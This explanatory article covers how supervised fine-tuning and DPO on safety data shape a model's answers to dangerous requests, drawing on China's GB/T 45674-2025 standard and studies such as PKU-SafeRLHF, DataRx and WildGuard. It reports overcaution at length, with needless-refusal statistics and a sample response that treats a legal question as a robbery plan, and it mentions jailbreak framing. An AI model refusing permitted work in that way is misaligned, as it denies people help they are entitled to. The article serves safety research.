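# Safe responses to dangerous requests in fine-tuning and preference data

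## How examples teach a model to answer dangerous requests

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model broad knowledge but no settled way of responding to requests. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Lambert (2025) describes a pretrained model that responds to a question about the capital of France with more questions, about Germany and Italy. Developers therefore train the model again on example responses. Writing, ranking and checking these responses, which people or other models do, is called data annotation.

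Some prompts in fine-tuning and preference data are *security-risk prompts*, requests whose direct answer would contain dangerous, illegal or otherwise prohibited content. Such content in a response is called *risk content*. A *safe response* contains no risk content and deals reasonably with the risk in the prompt. A refusal, which declines all or part of the request, can be a safe response, but it isn't always one, because a reply can decline at first and then supply the risk content anyway.

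An appendix to China's national standard GB/T 45674-2025, *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), includes a mild security-risk prompt in which a user asks how to download pirated software. The example response, four sentences in the original Chinese, declines to help, explains that downloading and using pirated software breaks Chinese copyright law, and suggests buying a licence or using a free legal alternative.

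### Supervised fine-tuning

The simplest way to use those four sentences is supervised fine-tuning, further training in which the model learns to reproduce example responses word by word. The training software joins prompt and response into one sequence of tokens, with markers that show where the user's text stops and the assistant's begins. It then moves along the response. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software looks up the probability of the token that the annotator actually wrote. The loss, which is the number that training reduces, adds up the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

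$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the example response with its $T$ tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the response tokens before it. The model's parameters, $\theta$, are the numbers that training adjusts, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns with those parameters. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. So if the model was about to open with a list of download sites, the first words of the refusal add a lot to the loss, and most of the adjustment goes toward making them more likely. After enough small steps over enough examples, the refusal becomes the likely continuation.

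The formula is the same one that developers use in pretraining, but Lambert explains that the data and the masking change. The software usually leaves the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so the model learns to produce responses but doesn't learn to predict what users ask. A dataset can therefore hold thousands of dangerous questions without training the model to write them. Every token in the response is a target, however, and the formula has no term for truth, legality or harm. If the annotator had pasted in a list of working piracy links, training would have made the model more likely to produce those links.

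Developers cannot write an example for every request, so the method is useful only because its effect spreads to requests the examples don't cover. The parameters that produce the answer about pirated software also produce the answer to a user who wants a cracked copy of a particular game. It is harder to predict how far the effect spreads. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) gave several open models 200 harmful English requests and translated variants of them in dozens of languages, then had another model judge the responses. Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct gave unsafe help with none of the English originals and 13.7% of the translated variants. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the rate fell from 13.0% in English to 5.3% for the translated variants. These are finished models with different training histories, so the figures cannot isolate the example data as the cause.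 But they make it doubtful that a model that refuses one wording of a request has learned a general rule about that request.

### Preference data and direct preference optimization

A single example shows the model what to write, while preference data compares responses to the same prompt, ranking them or marking them as better and worse. For the piracy request, the standard pairs the refusal with a second response that says pirated software saves a lot of money, warns about viruses and then offers download addresses (not printed in the standard). The refusal is the *positive example*, which training makes more likely, and the second response is the *negative example*, which training makes less likely. Papers often call them "chosen" and "rejected". In supervised fine-tuning, every example response is a positive example, because the method cannot train the model away from a response.

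Much early preference data came from people chatting with a model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic showed crowdworkers two possible responses at each step of a conversation. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the better response, while those on the harmlessness task tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the *more* harmful one. In the harmlessness half of the data, the positive example is therefore the response the worker did not pick.

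The older way to train on such pairs uses a reward model, a second model that scores responses to prompts. Developers train it to score the positive example above the negative one. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards responses that score highly, with a penalty for becoming too different from the original model.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the language model on the pairs themselves, with this loss:

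$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y^+) - \log \rho(y^-)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

- $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the positive example and $y^-$ the negative example. Many papers write $y_w$ and $y_l$, or $y_c$ and $y_r$.
- $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all such triples in the dataset.
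- $\rho$ is a fraction, and the loss contains one for the positive example and one for the negative example.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole response $y$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the reference model gives to it. The reference model is a frozen copy, usually of the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning.
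- $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer sets. A larger value holds the model closer to the reference.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Each fraction measures how far training has moved the probability of one response. At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves the probability of the answer with download addresses, the loss falls to about 0.63.

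The formula comes from reinforcement learning on a reward model, which trains a model to maximize its average reward minus a penalty, $\beta$ times its divergence from the reference. The exact solution multiplies the reference probability of each response by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward, and divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging this solution gives the reward of a response as the sum of two terms. The first is $\beta$ times the logarithm of a fraction like those in the loss, the probability that the best model gives to the response divided by the probability that the reference gives to it. The second is $\beta \log Z(x)$.

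Estimating $Z(x)$ takes a lot of computation because it sums over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues avoid this by assuming the Bradley–Terry model of preference, in which the chance that an annotator prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Because $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, it is the same for both responses and cancels. The DPO loss is the negative log-probability of the annotators' choices under that model.

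The DPO loss gives each pair a weight that is large when the model still ranks the pair the wrong way round and small when it ranks the pair correctly, so training concentrates on the dangerous requests that the model currently mishandles. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, the model could degenerate. The loss also depends only on the gap between the two responses, so a falling loss is weak evidence that the model now refuses more often. If the probability of the refusal halves and that of the piracy answer falls to an eighth, the loss again comes to 0.63. Lambert reports that both probabilities often fall in practice, an effect called preference displacement, and that some researchers think the lost probability moves to responses found nowhere in the data. The practical effect of this displacement is still poorly understood.

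DPO normally follows supervised fine-tuning rather than replacing it. When Rafailov and colleagues had no fine-tuned model to use as the reference, they made one through supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response in each pair. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning slightly outperformed DPO in several studies, and newer recipes add further stages, but developers still use DPO widely because it is simple and takes little compute.

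### Safety annotation and functional annotation

GB/T 45674-2025 divides annotation into *functional annotation*, which is example data made to teach ordinary tasks, and *safety annotation*, which is example data made to teach safe replies. Both can take the form of fine-tuning examples or preference pairs. In the standard's functional example, a traveller asks for an introduction to Beijing. The positive example describes the city, and the negative example advises against going there and recommends Nanjing. A negative example need not contain anything dangerous. This one is harmless but fails because it is useless to the traveller, whereas the one in the piracy pair fails because it helps the user infringe copyright.

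The standard sensibly requires separate written rules for the two kinds of example. An annotator who judges only how well a response serves the user could reasonably prefer the one with the download addresses. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly to judge helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Training on a mixture of both kinds of data largely fixed the problem, particularly in larger models. These results support judging the two kinds of example by different criteria, but they give no reason to keep them apart in training.

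### The standard and its central rule

China's State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration published GB/T 45674-2025 on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. The national technical committee on cybersecurity, TC260, proposed it. The national computer emergency response centre is listed first among the drafting organisations, which also include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Ant Group, Peking University, Tsinghua University and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

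The "T" in GB/T 45674 marks it as a recommended standard. All Chinese standards are voluntary except the mandatory national ones, according to SESEC's *Chinese Standardization*, a guide from a European project that follows Chinese standards. Standards Portal's *PRC Standards System* says companies "are encouraged to implement" the recommended ones. GB/T 45674 may carry more weight than this suggests, because its companion, GB/T 45654-2025, supports the official filing and registration of public AI services and refers readers to GB/T 45674 on annotation. The companion also sets basic requirements for those services. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published an English translation of it, CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The translation's introductory note questions how enforceable the stricter measures are while Chinese companies compete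 so hard and release models so quickly.

Both titles begin with "cybersecurity technology", which could mislead an English reader. The Chinese word 安全 (*ānquán*) covers both safety (protection from accidental harm) and security (protection from deliberate harm). The standard's own English term for safety annotation is "security data annotation", while CSET's translators mostly write "safety". An appendix to the companion standard lists the 31 risks that annotators must look for, in five groups: content that violates "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and content too inaccurate or unreliable for sensitive services such as medical information. The piracy request belongs under commercial violations. Hardly any of the risks concern computer security, and many are political, including the first, incitement to subvert state power,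 and harm to the national image. The note to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a translation of the 2024 draft of the annotation standard, says that safety and security in this sense extend to censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. Accepting the standard's method for making safe examples doesn't require accepting everything on its list.

Clause 8.3, the central rule of that method, requires positive examples in safety data to contain no risk content and to respond safely and reasonably to the risk in the prompt. Negative examples may contain risk content, as the piracy answer does.

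According to the standard's introduction, incomplete rules, loosely managed staff and unclear checking criteria in the annotation process can bring new risks into a model. A more basic reason to require safe responses is how the training methods work. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of whatever text fills the response field. DPO uses a comparison between two responses, and the better one can still be bad. Bai and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when their harmlessness workers kept steering conversations towards the worse response. This explored bad behaviour thoroughly, but the researchers concluded that it was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour. Automation does not remove the difficulty. Lambert reports that, for two open models released in 2025, the developers took the positive examples from a large model and the negative ones from a small model of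 the same family. It is sensible to expect the large model's responses to be better in general, but that does not establish that any particular one is safe.

It is less clear how strictly developers need to apply the rule. Lambert notes that models can recover from some noise in their fine-tuning data if further training stages follow. But that remark is about instruction data in general, where noise mostly means clumsy or mistaken answers. A later stage can also correct the problem only if its own positive examples are clean.

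## Choosing the prompts: which risks to cover, how many, and which harmless look-alikes

Before a team chooses prompts for safety data, it needs a list of the content it wants to keep out of the model's answers, because security-risk prompts are defined by what a direct answer would contain.

### Lists of risks

GB/T 45674-2025 takes 31 risks from its companion standard, ranging from subversion and terrorism to inaccurate and unreliable content. Four are catch-alls, such as "other commercial violations", so the list is open-ended.

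Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, drew up a shorter list. Their dataset, made mainly at Peking University, holds 44,600 prompts and 265,000 question-and-answer pairs, which people and AI models together checked against 19 categories of harm. The categories include national security, violence, copyright, drugs, privacy, cybercrime, environmental damage and animal abuse. Each unsafe pair also gets one of three severity levels:

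- Minor harm causes slight discomfort or a limited social effect, and people can deal with it themselves.
- Moderate harm may badly injure or even kill individuals, and calls for the government or professionals to step in.
- Severe harm strikes whole groups, with mass casualties or comparable losses, and recovery takes national or international resources.

The examples don't always fit the definitions. Minor harm is not supposed to break the law, but its examples include small-scale online extortion and unauthorised downloading. GB/T 45674's request for pirated software would probably count as minor harm.

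The two lists divide risks very differently. The Chinese standard has nine entries for discrimination (ethnicity, belief, age, occupation and so on), while Ji and colleagues' list has one. Their list has separate categories for drugs, human trafficking, cybercrime and animal abuse, which the standard covers only under catch-all entries or broad ones such as harm to another person's health. A team that collected 200 items for each entry in the standard would therefore have 1,800 about discrimination and might have none about computer viruses.

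Both lists cover political content. Ji and colleagues' national security category includes subverting the government and splitting the country. They count private discussion of "reactionary" topics as minor harm, and voicing support for overthrowing the government without acting on it as moderate harm. The standard adds harm to the national image. If a user asks for a persuasive essay on why a one-party state should hold free elections, an annotator working from either list could mark the essay as risk content and a refusal as the positive example. An annotator whose list covered only violence, crime and abuse would mark the essay as a good answer and the refusal as a mistake. Both would be following the rule that positive examples must be free of risk content, but models trained on their labels would learn opposite behaviour.

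In the Chinese standard GB/T 45674, "safe" partly means "correct". In one of its safety examples, a user asks whether the model knows how to build a perpetual-motion machine. The positive answer explains that such a machine would violate the laws of thermodynamics, and the negative answer gives design steps. The standard classifies the negative answer as gross scientific inaccuracy. None of Ji and colleagues' 19 categories covers it, since a wrong answer about perpetual motion causes none of the harms they list.

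Commercial filters differ too. Ji and colleagues tested several moderation tools, which flag unsafe text, on question-and-answer pairs. OpenAI's Moderation API, which they describe as filtering five major categories, caught only 5% of the unsafe pairs, although 96% of the pairs it flagged were unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard 2 caught 87%, and the filter that Ji and colleagues trained on their own data caught 94%. Training on that data gave their filter an advantage, and the tools may use different thresholds. But a figure as low as 5% is hard to explain unless OpenAI's tool was built to flag different things from those the annotators marked as unsafe.

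People who use the same list of risk categories still disagree about where one ends and the next begins. Ji and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 between their categories for economic crime and white-collar crime, and their filter identified exactly the right set of categories for only 71.3% of pairs. GB/T 45674 has no rule for counting an item that fits two risks, so a team has to make its own.

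After listing the risk categories, the team has to find prompts for them. Ji and colleagues wrote safety guidelines for each category and selected 30 example prompts covering the three severity levels. They then had language models generate new prompts in sets of three, from minor to severe, and required each prompt to violate one of the guidelines. Models produced 77.6% of the prompts this way. The method fills every category, including those that real users rarely ask about, but the prompts reflect what a model generates as a dangerous request, and real users are often vaguer. To partly address this, Ji and colleagues had a model add background and reasons to the prompts in the tone of a user.

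### How much safety data is enough

GB/T 45674, a standard from the Standardization Administration of China, requires safety data to cover the main risks on the list. It recommends, but does not require, at least 200 safety items for each risk and a safety share of at least 3% of all annotated items in the dataset. With 31 risks, 200 items each comes to 6,200. The 3% share exceeds that number only in datasets of more than about 206,700 items. A dataset of a million items, for example, would need 30,000 safety items to meet it.

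The 2024 draft, in CSET's translation, recommends that safety items make up at least 30% of fine-tuning data, ten times the final version's 3%, and sets no number per risk. For 206,700 examples, that would be about 62,000 safety items. Neither version gives a reason for its figure. The final version also does little to enforce the 3%. An assessor checks the share, but the list of results that a dataset must show to pass doesn't include it.

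Research on this question mostly starts from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) by Bianchi and colleagues. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) recounts their finding that a small amount of safety data can greatly reduce harmful output. To build their dataset of 2,483 examples, they took harmful prompts from an Anthropic collection of attempts to provoke bad behaviour, rewrote them as plain instructions, and had a language model write safe responses.

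Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, used the same dataset to measure how the number of safety examples affects the model's answers. They added between 50 and 1,000 randomly chosen safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instruction examples and trained Llama 2 7B on each mixture. One scoring model rated the harm in the answers to 700 dangerous prompts from 0 to 4. Another judged the answers to SALAD-Bench, a test whose prompts include disguised attacks.

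| Safety examples added | Share of the mixture | Harm score (0–4) | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.37 | about 58% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 2.16 | 50.7% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 1.84 | 38.7% |
| 150 | 0.7% | 1.48 | 27.4% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 0.95 | 14.4% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 0.64 | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 0.57 | 7.1% |

Most of the gain comes from the first 250 examples, and going from 500 to 1,000 adds little. A 3% share would be about 620 examples here, well above that 250. A 30% share would be about 8,600, more than three times the size of the whole Bianchi dataset. On this evidence, the final standard's 3% looks reasonable and the draft's 30% looks excessive.

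However, Pham and colleagues kept the ordinary data at 20,000 examples, so they could not tell whether the share of safety examples or their absolute number matters more. If it is the number, a team with a million examples would need far fewer than 30,000 safety examples. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) is weak evidence that the number matters more. The researchers trained reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, on 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 safety examples, and found that about 1,000 were enough for strong safety without a loss of reasoning ability.

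Results from a small Brazilian model suggest that timing matters too. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, first trained their model on 291,223 ordinary examples, after which it refused only about 1–3% of 218 dangerous test prompts. They then ran a separate, much shorter stage with 1,539 refusals, 280 helpful answers and 1,700 general examples, and the refusal rate rose to 97.2%. The refusals made up roughly 0.5% of all the examples the model had seen, but 44% of those in the last stage. A percentage of the whole dataset, like the standard's 3%, doesn't show whether the refusals were concentrated in one stage or spread through all of the training.

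All of these models are small by current standards, with at most a few billion parameters in the experiments that report a size, so the results don't establish an exact threshold for a frontier model. But across the experiments, the useful number of examples is consistently in the hundreds or low thousands, provided the examples are good.

### Which safety examples help most

Pham and colleagues used an automatic classifier to sort Bianchi's data into four types: refusals of harmful requests, safe answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests, and ordinary answers to harmless requests. They added 50 examples of one type at a time, and refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most. Spreading those refusals evenly over the categories of harm helped further when there were few examples. With 150 examples, the harm score fell to 1.19, compared with 1.48 for a random sample.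 With 1,000 examples, the advantage nearly disappeared (0.53 against 0.57), presumably because a large random sample covers most categories.

In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked instead whether an example teaches the particular model being trained anything new. As a first test, they gave a model dangerous prompts and separated the ones it already refused from the ones it answered harmfully. They paired every prompt in both groups with the same one-sentence refusal and fine-tuned the model on each group separately. In all three models they tried, training on the prompts the model had previously answered led to fewer harmful answers than training on those it had already refused. Because the responses were identical, the difference must have come from the choice of prompts.

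DataRx turns this into a score. For a prompt $x_i$, it compares the safe response in the dataset, $y_i^{\text{safe}}$, with the response that the model gives on its own, $y_i^{\text{orig}}$:

$$\text{score}_i = R(x_i, y_i^{\text{safe}}) - R(x_i, y_i^{\text{orig}}), \qquad R(d) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\cos\!\left(h^l(d), C_r^l\right) - \cos\!\left(h^l(d), C_c^l\right)\right]$$

Here $d$ is a prompt with a response, $L$ is the number of layers in the model, and $h^l(d)$ is the vector of internal activations at layer $l$ at the end of the response. $C_r^l$ is the average of these vectors over 100 examples of refusal, and $C_c^l$ is the average over 100 examples of harmful help. The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. $R$ is therefore high when the model internally represents a response as a refusal, and the score is high when the dataset pairs a refusal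 with a request that the model currently helps with. The team then trains on the highest-scoring examples.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models that already had safety training on seven ordinary tasks, such as mathematics and translation, and added one safety example for every hundred task examples. They took the safety examples from two public datasets, Aegis and BeaverTails, an earlier dataset related to PKU-SafeRLHF. The table shows the average percentage of dangerous prompts that the models answered unsafely.

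| Safety examples added | Llama 3 8B, BeaverTails | Llama 3 8B, Aegis | Mistral 7B, BeaverTails | Mistral 7B, Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 20.2 | 78.8 | 78.8 |
| Random choice | 59.2 | 7.5 | 88.3 | 37.8 |
| Refusals, balanced by category (Pham and colleagues' method) | 27.9 | 6.0 | 71.7 | 32.9 |
| DataRx | 13.7 | 4.3 | 62.4 | 30.0 |

With the same proportion of safety data, 1%, Llama 3's results ranged from 4.3% to 59.2%. Adding random examples from BeaverTails left the model much less safe than adding no safety data, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to noise in the dataset. One of DataRx's lowest-ranked examples pairs a question about slipping an insect into someone's food with a response that starts to help. Such an example would count as safety data under a quota like the standard's 3% unless a reviewer caught it.

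Part of DataRx's lead over random sampling comes from discarding bad responses, since it chooses only among refusals of harmful requests, while the random sample draws on the whole dataset. Pham and colleagues' method also discards bad responses, and it alone takes Llama 3 from 59.2% to 27.9% on BeaverTails. On Aegis, where random examples already work well, scoring improves Llama 3's result by only a further point or two. For a team with limited time, checking the responses probably comes first, followed by looking for prompts that the current model gets wrong.

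### Needless refusals and harmless look-alikes

Safety data made up entirely of dangerous prompts and refusals causes needless refusal, in which the model declines a harmless request, often because it resembles a dangerous one. The fine-tuning loss rewards the model for producing the refusal, but doesn't depend on the reason for it. If every training prompt that mentions killing ends in a refusal, the model can lower the loss just as much by refusing whenever the word "kill" appears as by recognising a wish to hurt someone.

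The usual test for needless refusals is XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, which contains safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as one asking how to kill (stop) a Python process. Pham and colleagues found that their models refused more of these prompts as the number of safety examples grew, even after the reduction in harm had levelled off. Zhang and colleagues also found that needless refusals on XSTest generally rose as their models became safer.

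The mix of examples matters at least as much as their number. An early version of Manacá's safety stage used 1,539 refusals, 145 helpful answers and 200 general examples. In a small test, the model refused all 16 dangerous prompts, but also half of the 34 harmless ones. When Menezes and colleagues raised the number of general examples to 1,700, needless refusals fell to 23.5%. The model still refused some people who wanted to help a friend in crisis. Adding more helpful answers to such prompts lowered the rate to 11.8%.

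They then varied only the share of general data, from 10% to 60%, and trained a new model at each step. Needless refusals dropped from 32.4% to 5.9% as the share rose to 50%, then went back up to 11.8% at 60%. The drop is convincing, but the rise is only two prompts out of 34. Safety fell from 100% to between 87.5% and 93.8% once general data reached 40%, a difference of one or two prompts out of 16. Menezes and colleagues recommend about 40% general data, but rightly call the exact optimum exploratory. On a larger test of 184 harmless prompts, the final model needlessly refused 9.2%.

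The trade-off is sharper in reasoning models. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, only 1.3–2.0% of attacks succeeded against models trained without harmless data, but these models needlessly refused up to 54.7% of harmless prompts. Adding harmless data sharply reduced needless refusals but raised the attack success rate to 4.0–7.3%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the attacks, but few people would keep using an assistant that refused half the harmless questions of this kind. The wording of the refusals also matters, and in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) its effect held for safety sets of 256 to 2,048 examples.

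These results matter for the 200-item recommendation. A team that added 6,200 safety items to 20,000 ordinary examples would have a safety share of 24%, not far below the draft's 30%. If most of those items were refusals, the team should expect the model to refuse too much. The standard doesn't require refusals, as the perpetual-motion example shows, and a small team would do well to include other kinds of responses.

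General data teaches a model to answer most requests. It does less to teach the boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse, because a request for a tiramisu recipe looks nothing like a request for bomb-making instructions. Harmless look-alikes are more useful for teaching that boundary because they share the vocabulary, framing or topic of a dangerous request, and the team pairs them with helpful answers.

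*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) used look-alikes of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model out of its safety training. The look-alikes had the role-play and hypothetical framing of a jailbreak but asked for something harmless. For each prompt, the researchers drew four answers from the model itself. If at least one was not a refusal, they kept the prompt and used one such answer as the training example, so nobody had to write the answers. Their 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time, and they kept 91% of the prompts.

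Those two figures show that the method discards the prompts on which the model most needs correcting. If the refusals had fallen at random, the chance of four in a row would have been about one in a thousand, and the method would have kept nearly every prompt. The model must instead have refused some prompts almost every time. A team could write answers to the discarded prompts by hand or take them from another model.

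Teams can also take harmless look-alikes from public tests. OR-Bench-Hard collects safe prompts that seem toxic and that leading models refused when its makers tried them. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), which studies a way of changing a model's behaviour through its internal activations, used 1,000 of these prompts for training, alongside 1,844 harmful ones. Prompts used in training can no longer measure needless refusal fairly, so a team that borrows from a public test needs other prompts to check the result.

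### Which requests a model must refuse

The companion standard, GB/T 45654-2025, requires a service to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously induce the model to generate illegal or unhealthy information. In CSET's translation, "all other questions shall be answered". "Illegal and unhealthy" information means the first 29 risks on the list, so the service must answer a question that merely invites a scientific error, like the one about perpetual motion.

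Under the rule, a model should refuse only some security-risk prompts. It should answer the rest, and GB/T 45674 requires those answers to handle the risk safely and reasonably. The companion standard has one test bank of questions the model must refuse and another of questions it must not. The model should refuse at least 95% of the first bank and at most 5% of the second. The second bank includes questions about China's political system, beliefs and history, so a developer cannot pass by making the model avoid politics altogether. Manacá's 9.2% would exceed the 5% limit, although its test used different questions.

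The standard relies heavily on the word "obviously" but doesn't define it, so annotators need a firmer test for borderline cases. The most workable one is to imagine the direct answer and ask what harm it would add.

**A request with unclear intent.** Bianchi's dataset contains an instruction to research the laws on store robberies in Kentucky. The user could be a law student, a shop assistant, a victim or somebody planning a robbery. The response in the dataset is written as if the user were planning one, and says that robbery is illegal and that there are legal ways to make a living. Pham and colleagues present this response as an example of a needless refusal. A direct answer would explain how Kentucky defines robbery and what the penalties are. That information is public, and would mostly give a would-be robber reasons not to do it. The request is neither extreme nor an obvious attempt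 to get illegal content, so under the standard's rule the model should answer it. The team should keep the prompt, because it is a good look-alike, but replace the response. Training on the original response would teach the model to assume that people who ask about the law on a crime plan to commit it.

A stated reason, such as that the question is for an essay, wouldn't change this much, because anyone can type one and the answer contains the same information either way. The reason matters more when it changes what the user is asking for, for example to a summary for a shop's staff handbook.

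**A dual-use request.** Some knowledge helps both people who protect others and people who want to harm them. Suppose a user asks how computer viruses spread through an office network. Administrators need to know this, but Ji and colleagues list spreading viruses through local networks as a moderate harm. The model should explain in general terms that infections travel through shared folders, reused passwords and out-of-date machines, because any introductory security course teaches this and an attacker gains very little from it. It should refuse a request for a working virus, because a direct answer would give the user the means to do harm. The team can put both requests in the data, the first with a full explanation and the second with a refusal. Both share a topic and most of their vocabulary, so the model can't separate them by spotting the word "virus".

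The boundary should also depend on how severe the harm could be. Even fairly general advice about a pathogen that could cause a pandemic may help the wrong person, and nobody can undo the mistake. A team could reasonably refuse more there than the word "obviously" suggests, and accept that this will annoy some honest biologists. For an unauthorised download, a needless refusal may well do more damage than a slightly too helpful answer. Annotators can record this difference with Ji and colleagues' severity levels. GB/T 45674 has no equivalent, and recommends 200 items each for terrorism and discrimination by occupation.

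## Judging whether a response is safe

Once a team has its prompts, annotators write or collect responses and decide which can serve as positive examples. For safety data, clause 8.3(a) of GB/T 45674-2025 requires a positive example to contain no risk content and to respond safely and reasonably to the risk in the prompt. The standard doesn't define "reasonably". Clause 6(g) comes closest, by requiring a team's annotation rules to show, with examples, how to write responses that avoid the risk and guide the user in a positive direction.

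### Why the clause needs both conditions

The ban on risk content applies to the whole response, whatever the user asked about, while the duty to respond reasonably concerns the risk the user raised. A response can therefore meet either condition without meeting the other.

If the ban were the only condition, a blank reply or a paragraph about the weather would pass as a response to the request for pirated software. If a user said they planned to run every red light on the way home, "Good idea!" would arguably pass too, because it encourages the user but contains no instructions.

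If annotators checked only the duty to respond reasonably, they could accept a reply that declines the piracy request, explains copyright law, recommends a free program and then blames piracy on an ethnic group. The reply handles the copyright risk well, but it is discriminatory, a risk unrelated to the prompt and listed separately among the 31. The word "safe" probably already excludes such a reply, but annotators can check a response against a list far more consistently than they can answer a vague question like "is this safe and reasonable?"

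Under the general checks in clause 8.1(d), reviewers make sure that a response fully meets the prompt's constraints and expected goals, which seems to conflict with clause 8.3(a). Read literally, the general check would fail the piracy refusal, since the user's goal was to get the software. The only sensible reading is that clause 8.3(a) takes priority for safety data, and that the general check is meant to catch replies that misunderstand the request.

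### The worked examples

In the piracy example, the response opens with a refusal and leaves out the download addresses, which is enough to satisfy the ban. The legal reason and the lawful alternatives address what the user presumably wanted, which was free or cheap software. The virus warning in the negative example doesn't change the verdict, because it protects the downloader but not the copyright owner.

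Neither response in the perpetual-motion example refuses. The positive response cites the laws of thermodynamics and adds that any design that supposedly works would need rigorous scientific review. The negative response gives design steps, including safety valves and overload protection, for a machine that cannot exist. The risk is that the user believes something false. A refusal would leave that belief in place and might even suggest that the model was withholding information, so "I can't help with that" would be a poor reply here, though it would be tolerable for the piracy request.

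The 2024 draft, in CSET's translation, used a different example, dropped from the final version, in which a user asks how to run a red light safely. The positive response says that running a red light is illegal and endangers the user and everyone else on the road, and tells the user to stop and wait for green, without explicitly refusing. The negative response praises the time saved, then advises the user on avoiding detection and choosing a moment when no other vehicles are nearby.

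Choosing an empty road would make the act less dangerous, but the draft still treats the response as a negative example. It's easy to agree, because the user can wait. This reasoning is harder to apply to drug use, where doctors often give safety advice to people who aren't going to stop. The standard has no exception for such advice, so a team that wants one has to argue that the advice is not risk content and write that into its own rules.

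### Refusing and being safe

*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset and a moderation model that label refusal separately from safety. The two are easily conflated because so many positive examples are refusals. For each exchange, annotators judge whether the request is harmful, whether the response is a refusal, and whether the response is harmful.

Their main reason is safe questions that look dangerous, such as the one in XSTest about killing a Python process. A correct answer and a needless refusal are both harmless, so a harm label doesn't distinguish between them.

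Rao and colleagues tested how well a harm label can substitute for a refusal label. They took Llama Guard 2, which labels only harm, and counted every response it classified as safe as a refusal. On responses to XSTest prompts, its F1 score was 90.8 out of 100 for detecting harm but only 64.1 for detecting refusals. (F1 combines how many of the relevant responses a tool finds with how often it is right when it reports one.) GPT-4, which they asked directly about refusal, scored 98.1. The substitution fails on harmless requests. On harmful prompts alone it scored 85.0, as one would expect, since a safe response to a harmful request is usually a refusal.

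Researchers still use separate labels for harmful content and refusals. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, studied how the first few words of a response steer a model that has had only pretraining. An apologetic opening made the model refuse both dangerous and harmless requests. Measuring only harmful content would have missed the needless refusals.

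Rao and colleagues count a response as a refusal if it declines outright, steers the user towards something else, gives general information while explicitly avoiding the specific question, or does only some of the tasks in a request. The draft's red-light response is therefore a refusal, although it never uses the word "can't". A reply is not a refusal, whatever its wording, if it declines and then complies, complies with a disclaimer, hides the answer in a story or a role, or attempts the task badly.

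A refusal in this sense can also be harmful. Suppose a user asks for a threatening letter and the recipient's home address. If the model refuses to write the letter but supplies the address, an annotator should mark the response as both a refusal and harmful. But when Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 to label and filter their training data, they told it to assess harm only if the response did not refuse. Mixed replies like this one could therefore pass the filter.

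### Reading the answer with the question

WildGuard instructs annotators to judge harm from the response alone. In *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), annotators instead judge the question and answer together, and mark the pair safe only if it neither causes nor promotes harm in any of 14 categories. A pair with a dangerous question can still be safe, because a good answer can remove the risk.

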